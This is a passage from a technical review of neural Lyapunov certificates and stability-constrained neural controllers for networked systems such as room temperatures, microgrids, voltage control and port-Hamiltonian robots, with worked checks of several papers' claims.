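The theorem requires the next state from every sample point, the coupling graph and the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, but not the equations of motion. An estimate of that constant can be too low. An earlier paper, *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (Basu, Dey and Jagtap, 2025), trains one network for a whole system and estimates the constant from sampled slopes. For an electric motor, the estimate was 0.048. But in the printed equations, the next current is 0.9 times the present one plus smaller terms, so the constant is at least 0.9. With a value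 of 0.9, the required margin rises from 0.006 to 0.0108, and the trained function's margin of 0.01 is too small.

Pairs of nearly equal states cause a more basic difficulty. For two sample points a distance s apart, the upper and lower bounds on Vᵢ, each with its margin, together require

(b − a)s^κ ≥ 2m.

The left side is zero when the points coincide, and the Lipschitz assumption limits it to √2Ls. Since m is at least √2Lε, sample points must be at least 2ε apart. But every state must also lie within ε of a sample point. Points exactly 2ε apart satisfy both requirements on a line, but in a plane, discs of radius ε around points at least 2ε apart cannot overlap, so they leave gaps. Balls in three dimensions leave gaps for the same reason. Three rooms have three state variables, so no set of samples can meet the theorem's conditions.

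The usual trouble near the target now arises near every pair of equal states. The proof would work if it left out pairs closer than some distance, but it would then show only that trajectories come close to each other. Another way is to work with derivatives. If the absolute partial derivatives of each unit's next state, with respect to its own state and its neighbours' states, add up to less than some fixed number below 1, the largest difference in the network shrinks at every step. For the rooms, this sum is 1 − θ everywhere, which leaves room for a margin at every state. The check also involves only one copy of the system. Tran and colleagues prove that contraction analysis, the general method based on such derivatives, is equivalent to exponential incremental stability when the dynamics are smooth. For an unknown model, the engineer would have to know how fast the derivatives can change.

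### The cost of one check

Let each unit have n state variables and at most d neighbours. With R sample values per variable, the check for one unit covers R^(2n(d+1)) pairs of states, regardless of the number of units in the network. The check for a single certificate of all N units covers R^(2nN) pairs. Outside inputs multiply both numbers in a similar way. For ten rooms, each with one state variable and two neighbours, ten values per variable give a million pairs for the local check and 10²⁰ for the single certificate.

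The number of pairs does grow with the number of neighbours. Having four neighbours instead of two raises it from a million to 10¹⁰, and Basu and colleagues note that the saving disappears if every unit influences every other. These figures leave out the units two links away. Including them brings the count to five rooms, or 10¹⁰ pairs, in the ring and 13 rooms, or 10²⁶ pairs, in a square grid.

Functions that depend only on a unit's own state avoid this second ring of neighbours, because only that unit's next state matters. Neighbour-dependent functions are more flexible because they can contain products of neighbouring states, which a separable sum cannot. They might therefore certify networks that have no separable Lyapunov function, though neither experiment requires this flexibility.

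### A thousand rooms

The second test network is also a ring, but influence runs in one direction only. Each unit follows

x₁' = 0.8x₁ − 0.1√(x₁² + x₂²) − 0.02y₁

x₂' = 0.9x₂ − 0.1x₁ − 0.03y₂,

where the prime marks the next value and y is the state of the next unit in the ring. Basu and colleagues trained on ten units, then fine-tuned the network for larger rings.

| | Rooms | Two-state units |
|---|---|---|
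| State variables with 1,000 units | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Range of each variable | −10 to 10 | −20 to 20 |
| Lipschitz constant L | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Sample distance ε | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Training and verification, 10 units | 45 min | 2 h |
| Fine-tuning up to 1,000 units | 20 min | 40 min |

The paper does not report the number of samples or test an earlier method for comparison, so only the formulas above support the claimed saving. Its plots show a few trajectories approaching each other and V falling.

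The printed numbers for the rooms fail the test because the margin, 0.0003, is smaller than √2 × 1.25 × 0.0002, which is about 0.00035. A slightly finer set of samples would correct this. The running time is harder to explain. With ε = 0.0002, each temperature needs at least 50,000 sample values, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁸ pairs for three rooms. A computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need some 500 billion years. The two-state units require about 2.6 × 10³⁴ pairs. The reported runs must have checked far fewer pairs than the theorem requires.

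Both networks are nevertheless incrementally stable, and a short calculation proves it. The argument for the rooms is above. For the two-state units, let M be the largest value of |e₁| and |e₂|/1.46 anywhere in the ring. The square root changes by no more than the distance between the two states, so after one step |e₁| is at most

(0.8 + 0.1√(1 + 1.46²) + 0.02)M = 0.997M,

and |e₂|/1.46 is at most (0.9 + 0.1/1.46 + 0.03)M = 0.9985M. M therefore shrinks at every step, for a ring of any size and from any starting states. The experiments show that the graph network can be trained on such systems, but not that it can certify a system that is hard to certify by hand.

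The hand proof also avoids a problem with the sampled region, which is that trajectories can leave it. For example, a unit at (−20, 20) whose neighbour has y₂ = −20 moves to x₂ = 20.6. Narrowing the range of x₁ to −13.6 to 13.6, while keeping the range of x₂ at −20 to 20, would keep all trajectories inside.

*Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei, 2025) takes a different approach for networks in which doubling all the states doubles all the next states, as it does for the two-state units. The method samples pairs of states and neighbour inputs on a sphere, and scaling extends the result to all states. Each function depends on only one unit, and a small-gain condition combines the functions. Zaker and colleagues apply the method to 10,000 oscillators and allow for noisy measurements. However, their published sampling condition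 also requires a margin for nearly equal pairs, so it needs a similar repair.

### Using the certificate on a new graph

NeurISS and the graph network both share weights between units. The graph network differs in that each function takes input from neighbouring units, the equations may be unknown, and the method includes a verification step. NeurISS, however, trains controllers, which Basu and colleagues leave to future work. Only the NeurISS lemma on uncertain parameters requires control-affine dynamics, in which the control action enters linearly, though Zhang and colleagues list this requirement among the limitations of NeurISS. Their composition rule and transfer lemma apply to general dynamics.

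For larger networks, Basu and colleagues rely on two known properties of graph networks. The first is that renumbering the nodes only renumbers the outputs, which covers relabelling a graph but not enlarging it. The second is a transfer result for graphs of different sizes, from *Graphon Neural Networks and the Transferability of Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which explicitly excludes sparser graphs. A ring is very sparse because each room has two neighbours however many rooms there are. The result also compares the network's outputs on two graphs, and similar outputs are not enough to prove an inequality at every state.

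For rings, matching neighbourhoods works better, as it did for platoons. The local inequalities involve at most five consecutive rooms, so a certificate proved for ten rooms would hold for 1,000 without fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes the weights, the new functions need a new proof.

A graph with different neighbourhoods always needs a new check. In a square grid, each room has four neighbours, so the sum of their temperatures can reach 40, but training on the ring covered sums only up to 20. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a network trained on graphs with too little variety can fail badly on graphs of other sizes, even when the task is counting edges, which one round of message passing can do exactly.

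## Power grids and energy-based controllers: stability from the controller's form

The methods described so far train a network and then try to prove something about it. The alternative is to restrict the neural controller to a form in which every setting of its weights gives a stable closed loop. Engineers prove stability once, by hand, and can then train the controller however they like. This requires a plant with a suitable structure, which many models of power grids have.

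### A certificate for four microgrids

*Transient Stability Assessment of Networked Microgrids Using Neural Lyapunov Methods* (Huang, Gao and Xie, 2020) still verifies stability after training. Its microgrids exchange power over distribution lines and use ordinary droop control. The only neural network is a single certificate for the joint state, with six or eight hidden units. Training is counterexample-guided, with dReal searching a ball around the target after every 10 to 30 steps.

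| System | State variables | Radius of the ball | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One microgrid on a main grid | 2 | 1.5 | 32 s |
| Three microgrids | 4 | 0.4 | 23,738 s |
| Four microgrids on a 123-node feeder | 4 | 0.7 | 2,902 s |

The feeder has 123 nodes, but the model keeps only one voltage angle per microgrid, so the solver works in four dimensions. Huang and colleagues say the solver step requires a lot of computation and leave larger systems to future work.

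A grid operator can use the finished certificate quickly, without running a simulation. In the feeder test, a fifth microgrid disconnects, and the operator wants to know whether the other four will settle. The operator evaluates V at the measured state and gets 0.12, which is below 0.69, the level that bounds the estimated safe region.

However, the solver did not verify that level. It should be the smallest value of V on the surface of the ball, and Huang and colleagues searched for it numerically from 100 random starting points, which can miss the minimum. One more dReal query over the surface could have confirmed a safe level.

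Engineers have long used hand-written energy functions for high-voltage transmission grids, whose lines lose little power. Huang and colleagues explain that no such function exists for their microgrids, because distribution lines have too much resistance. Where an energy function exists, it can replace the trained certificate.

### Why a monotone response removes energy

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, assume lines without losses. A bus is a point where generators, loads or inverters connect to the grid. Bus i has a voltage angle θᵢ and a deviation ωᵢ from the nominal frequency:

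dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Here Mᵢ is the inertia of the generators, pᵢ the net power fed in, Dᵢ > 0 the natural damping and Bᵢⱼ the strength of a line. The neural controller uᵢ takes only its own bus's frequency as input and sets how much power the inverters there hold back. Cui and colleagues require uᵢ to be zero at ωᵢ = 0 and never to decrease as ωᵢ rises.

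At equilibrium all buses share one frequency deviation ω*. Write Δωᵢ = ωᵢ − ω* and Δuᵢ = uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*). The energy E consists of a kinetic part, ½ΣMᵢΔωᵢ², and a potential part stored in the angle differences. Subtract the equilibrium equation from the second equation above, multiply by Δωᵢ and add over all buses. The left side becomes the rate of change of the kinetic energy. The line terms on the right equal the rate at which the potential energy falls, because a lossless line takes as much power from one end as it delivers at the other. What remains is

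dE/dt = −Σ DᵢΔωᵢ² − Σ ΔωᵢΔuᵢ.

If uᵢ never decreases as ωᵢ increases, Δωᵢ and Δuᵢ never have opposite signs, so no controller can add energy. This argument doesn't depend on the number of buses, the layout of the lines or the weights of the neural networks. Cui and colleagues add a small extra term to E to prove exponential convergence.

A network with one input is easy to keep monotone. For example,

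u(ω) = 2 max(0, ω) − 1.5 max(0, ω − 0.1) + 2.5 max(0, ω − 0.3)

has slope 2 up to 0.1, slope 0.5 up to 0.3 and slope 3 beyond. Training adjusts the slopes and the distances between the breakpoints, and the program keeps both from going negative. A mirrored network handles negative deviations. Cui and colleagues prove that with enough units this form can approximate any monotone function through the origin whose slope is bounded.

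Their theorem overstates the region of attraction because it includes every state in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, however far apart the frequencies are. Two generators with M = B = 1, very little damping and control, and no power flowing between them at equilibrium are a counterexample. If they start with equal angles but frequencies that differ by 3, the angle difference passes 180 degrees and does not return to zero. A correct region is a level set of E that stays within the 90-degree limit.

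Cui and colleagues tested the controllers on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. Training also converged for an unrestricted network, but the resulting controller caused large oscillations. Each training run covered only two seconds, so the loss did not measure what happened later. The monotone controllers kept the grid stable, even though the simulated generators had more detailed dynamics than those in the proof. Cui and colleagues report that these controllers also outperformed the best linear droop control.

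If generation and demand do not match, this kind of control settles slightly off the nominal frequency. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) instead applies monotone networks to an integral variable. Integral control is the usual way to remove a lasting error.

### Voltage control without a model of the grid

Solar panels can push the voltage on a distribution line too high at noon, and heavy demand can pull it too low in the evening. Inverters can correct this with reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy but shifts the voltage. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, use the linear model

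v = Xq + v_env, dqᵢ/dt = gᵢ(vᵢ),

where v lists the voltages, q the reactive power at each bus and v_env the effect of everything outside the controllers' influence. The matrix X depends on the lines and is positive definite. Each controller gᵢ is zero while its voltage is within 5 percent of nominal, and strictly decreasing outside that range.

The Lyapunov function is V = ½gᵀXg. Since dv/dt = Xg,

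dV/dt = (Xg)ᵀ dg/dt = Σ gᵢ′(vᵢ)(dvᵢ/dt)².

The slopes gᵢ′ are never positive, so V cannot rise. V also cannot stop falling while some voltages are out of range. The block of X for those buses is itself positive definite, so at least one of their voltages must still be changing.

The proof does not use the values of X, so the same controllers remain stable in this model even though grid operators often reconfigure their lines and may not know the exact parameters. A trained certificate of the kind Huang and colleagues used would have to be checked again after each change.

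Real controllers act in steps, which makes the stability condition depend on the size of the grid again. With one bus and steps of length ΔT, a controller of slope −k multiplies the voltage error by 1 − ΔT·X·k at each step, so k must stay below 2/(ΔT·X) or the corrections overshoot by more and more. In *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding condition for many buses. The matrix (2/ΔT)X⁻¹ − K must be positive definite, where K is the diagonal matrix of the slopes kᵢ.

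If all buses use the same slope k, then k must be below 2/ΔT divided by the largest eigenvalue of X. On a straight feeder with equally spaced buses, that eigenvalue grows roughly with the square of the number of buses. Going from 10 buses to 100 cuts the maximum slope by a factor of about 91.

Inverters typically sample thousands of times per second, so Feng and colleagues consider the limit harmless in most cases. Their own tests were closer to it. For the 13-bus grid, they report that any rate above 0.82 steps per second is enough, and they tested at one step per second. Shi, Qu and colleagues had earlier tested with six-second steps, which their continuous-time theorem does not cover. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) also limits the slopes, and shows that a controller trained without that limit oscillates.

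### Tests on 13 to 123 buses

On 500 simulated voltage problems per grid, both voltage papers compare a linear controller, the monotone network and an unrestricted network trained with DDPG, a common reinforcement-learning method. The first row of the table comes from Shi, Qu and colleagues, and the others come from Feng and colleagues. "Saving" is the reduction in reactive power relative to the linear controller. The last column gives the share of problems that the unrestricted network failed to solve.

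| Grid | Buses with controllers | Mean recovery steps: linear / monotone / unrestricted | Saving, monotone | Unrestricted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 buses | 5 | 48.4 / 32.0 / 42.9 | 33% | 30–40% |
| 13 buses, one phase | 3 | 5.3 / 4.5 / 6.6 | 18% | about 4% |
| 123 buses, one phase | 14 | 41.3 / 32.4 / 73.9 | 23% | about 63% |
| 13 buses, three phases | all but the substation | 19.8 / 14.6 / 73.3 | 36% | 66% |
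| 123 buses, three phases | 14 | 18.2 / 12.7 / 59.8 | 28% | 57% |

The monotone controllers restored the voltage every time. Feng and colleagues also tuned the slopes of the linear controller by reinforcement learning, so a badly set baseline does not explain the savings in their rows. On the single-phase 13-bus grid, they added a central controller that had access to X and planned 30 steps ahead. It took 450 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.37 milliseconds for the monotone network, and used slightly more reactive power. Feng and colleagues attribute the extra reactive power to the central controller's linear model, since the monotone networks were trained on the nonlinear simulator.

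When the unrestricted network succeeded on the three-phase 123-bus grid, it was fast, taking 6.1 steps on average. Feng and colleagues attribute the restricted controllers' slower response to the narrower class they are drawn from. The comparison may exaggerate the slowdown, because the problems the unrestricted network solved may have been the easier ones.

The proof uses a simplified model that omits power losses in the lines. Feng and colleagues say they use this model only for the theory, and that the controllers also stabilised the nonlinear simulations. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers only buses with a controller, of which there were 14 in the 123-bus tests. The model also puts no limit on q, but an inverter at its maximum reactive power may be unable to restore the voltage.

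Buses that can exchange measurements have more freedom. The calculation for V still works when each gᵢ depends on several voltages, provided that J + Jᵀ is negative definite, where J is the matrix of all the slopes. For instance, bus 1 may respond three times as strongly to bus 2's voltage as to its own if bus 2 responds to bus 1's voltage with equal strength and opposite sign. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) uses this kind of collective monotonicity and trains controllers that satisfy it for whatever communication links exist. The paper describes this requirement as less conservative than a condition on each bus.

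### Joining parts that store energy

The frequency proof worked because lossless lines pass energy on without creating any. Port-Hamiltonian models extend this bookkeeping to other machines, including robots, vehicles and chemical reactors. Furieri, Galimberti and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed neural network control with dependability guarantees*, write a network of such subsystems as

dx/dt = (Ω − R)∇V + FG∇V + Gᵀu, y = G∇V.

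V is the sum of the energies stored in the subsystems, u is the control and y is the measured output. Ω describes how energy moves within each subsystem, for example between a spring and a mass. R describes friction and other dissipation, and has no negative eigenvalues. FG describes the coupling. Ω and FG must be skew-symmetric, which means each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal.

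For any skew-symmetric matrix A and any vector s, the terms of sᵀAs cancel in pairs. Multiplying the equation by ∇V therefore removes both Ω and the coupling:

dV/dt = −∇VᵀR∇V + yᵀu.

The first term is the energy lost to friction and the second is the power supplied by the controller. Furieri and colleagues give the controller an internal state ξ and a stored energy Φ(ξ), which can be a deep neural network:

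dξ/dt = (J − R_c)∇Φ + Ky, u = −Kᵀ∇Φ,

where J is skew-symmetric and R_c has no negative eigenvalues. The controller's energy changes at the rate −∇ΦᵀR_c∇Φ + ∇ΦᵀKy. The last term cancels yᵀu, because whatever energy the plant gives up through this connection, the controller receives. The total V + Φ can therefore never rise, for any weights and any number of subsystems, as long as the weights stay fixed.

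The pair dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 3x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 3x₁, which failed the small-gain test, is a port-Hamiltonian network. Each subsystem stores energy ½xᵢ², and the coupling only transfers energy between them.

Furieri and colleagues also keep the controller distributed. No unit needs data from the whole network if J, R_c and K link only nearby units and Φ is a sum of energies that each depend on a few neighbouring controllers. When units can communicate only with their direct neighbours, each energy can depend on only one controller's state.

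Training also has to preserve the required forms of J and R_c. One way is to set J = A − Aᵀ and R_c = BᵀB, which have those forms for any matrices A and B, so ordinary gradient descent needs no constraints. Zakwan and Ferrari Trecate (2024), in *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Models for Nonlinear Distributed Control*, also choose the controller's parameters without constraints.

### Stable, but not always at the target

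If every part of every subsystem has friction and each stored energy is strongly convex, the states converge to the minimum of V. Otherwise, Furieri and colleagues prove only that the states approach a set on which no energy is lost, and say that engineers must work out this set case by case.

For example, suppose a spring pulls a robot of mass 1 towards its goal with force −q, where q is the robot's distance from the goal, and friction slows the robot down. Let the controller have J = R_c = 0, K = 1 and Φ = ½ξ². If the robot starts at rest at q = 2 with ξ = 0, then ξ always equals q − 2 and the control force is 2 − q. The robot stops where the spring and control forces balance, at q = 1, halfway to its goal. With any positive R_c, ξ would decay to zero and the robot would reach its goal.

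Dissipation can hinder training over long runs because the gradient can shrink to almost nothing as it propagates back to the early steps. Furieri and colleagues prove that this does not happen when the dynamics have no dissipation. They also let the weights vary over time during the training period and then freeze them. Changing the weights can add energy, so the stability argument applies only after they are frozen.

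In experiments on a multi-robot task with collision avoidance, the restricted controllers matched the performance of general neural networks. The theorem does not cover collisions, so the evidence for collision avoidance is only experimental.

### Delays, safety limits and larger networks

Communication delays disrupt the cancellation. If each subsystem in the pair above receives the other's state τ seconds late, the energy one gives up no longer matches what the other takes in at the same moment, and the pair becomes unstable once τ exceeds about 0.12 seconds. If the couplings were weak enough to pass the small-gain test, the pair would remain stable under any finite delay. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues criticized port-Hamiltonian controllers for depending on assumptions about dissipation and not explicitly considering communication delays. They also wrote that other stable-by-design controllers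 mainly address single systems.

A unit can exceed its limits even while the energy V is falling. Suppose each bus must stay within 5 percent of its nominal voltage, and one bus is 6 percent below while its neighbour is 4.9 percent above. The first bus's controller raises its reactive power, which also raises the neighbour's voltage and can push it past the 5 percent limit, even though V falls throughout. Keeping each bus in range at all times would also require a barrier condition.

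The total energy is a sum over all units, so the bound for a single unit also weakens as the network grows. The scalable ISS work on inverters was meant to prevent this weakening.

Many plants do not have the required structure. In a column of trucks where each reacts only to the one ahead, influence runs one way, so the coupling is not skew-symmetric. Huang and colleagues' microgrids are connected by lossy lines, which rule out the standard energy function. For general nonlinear systems, *Stability-constrained Learning*, a project page from Shi's group at UC San Diego, recommends adding the stability conditions to training as constraints, but a controller trained this way still needs a verifier.
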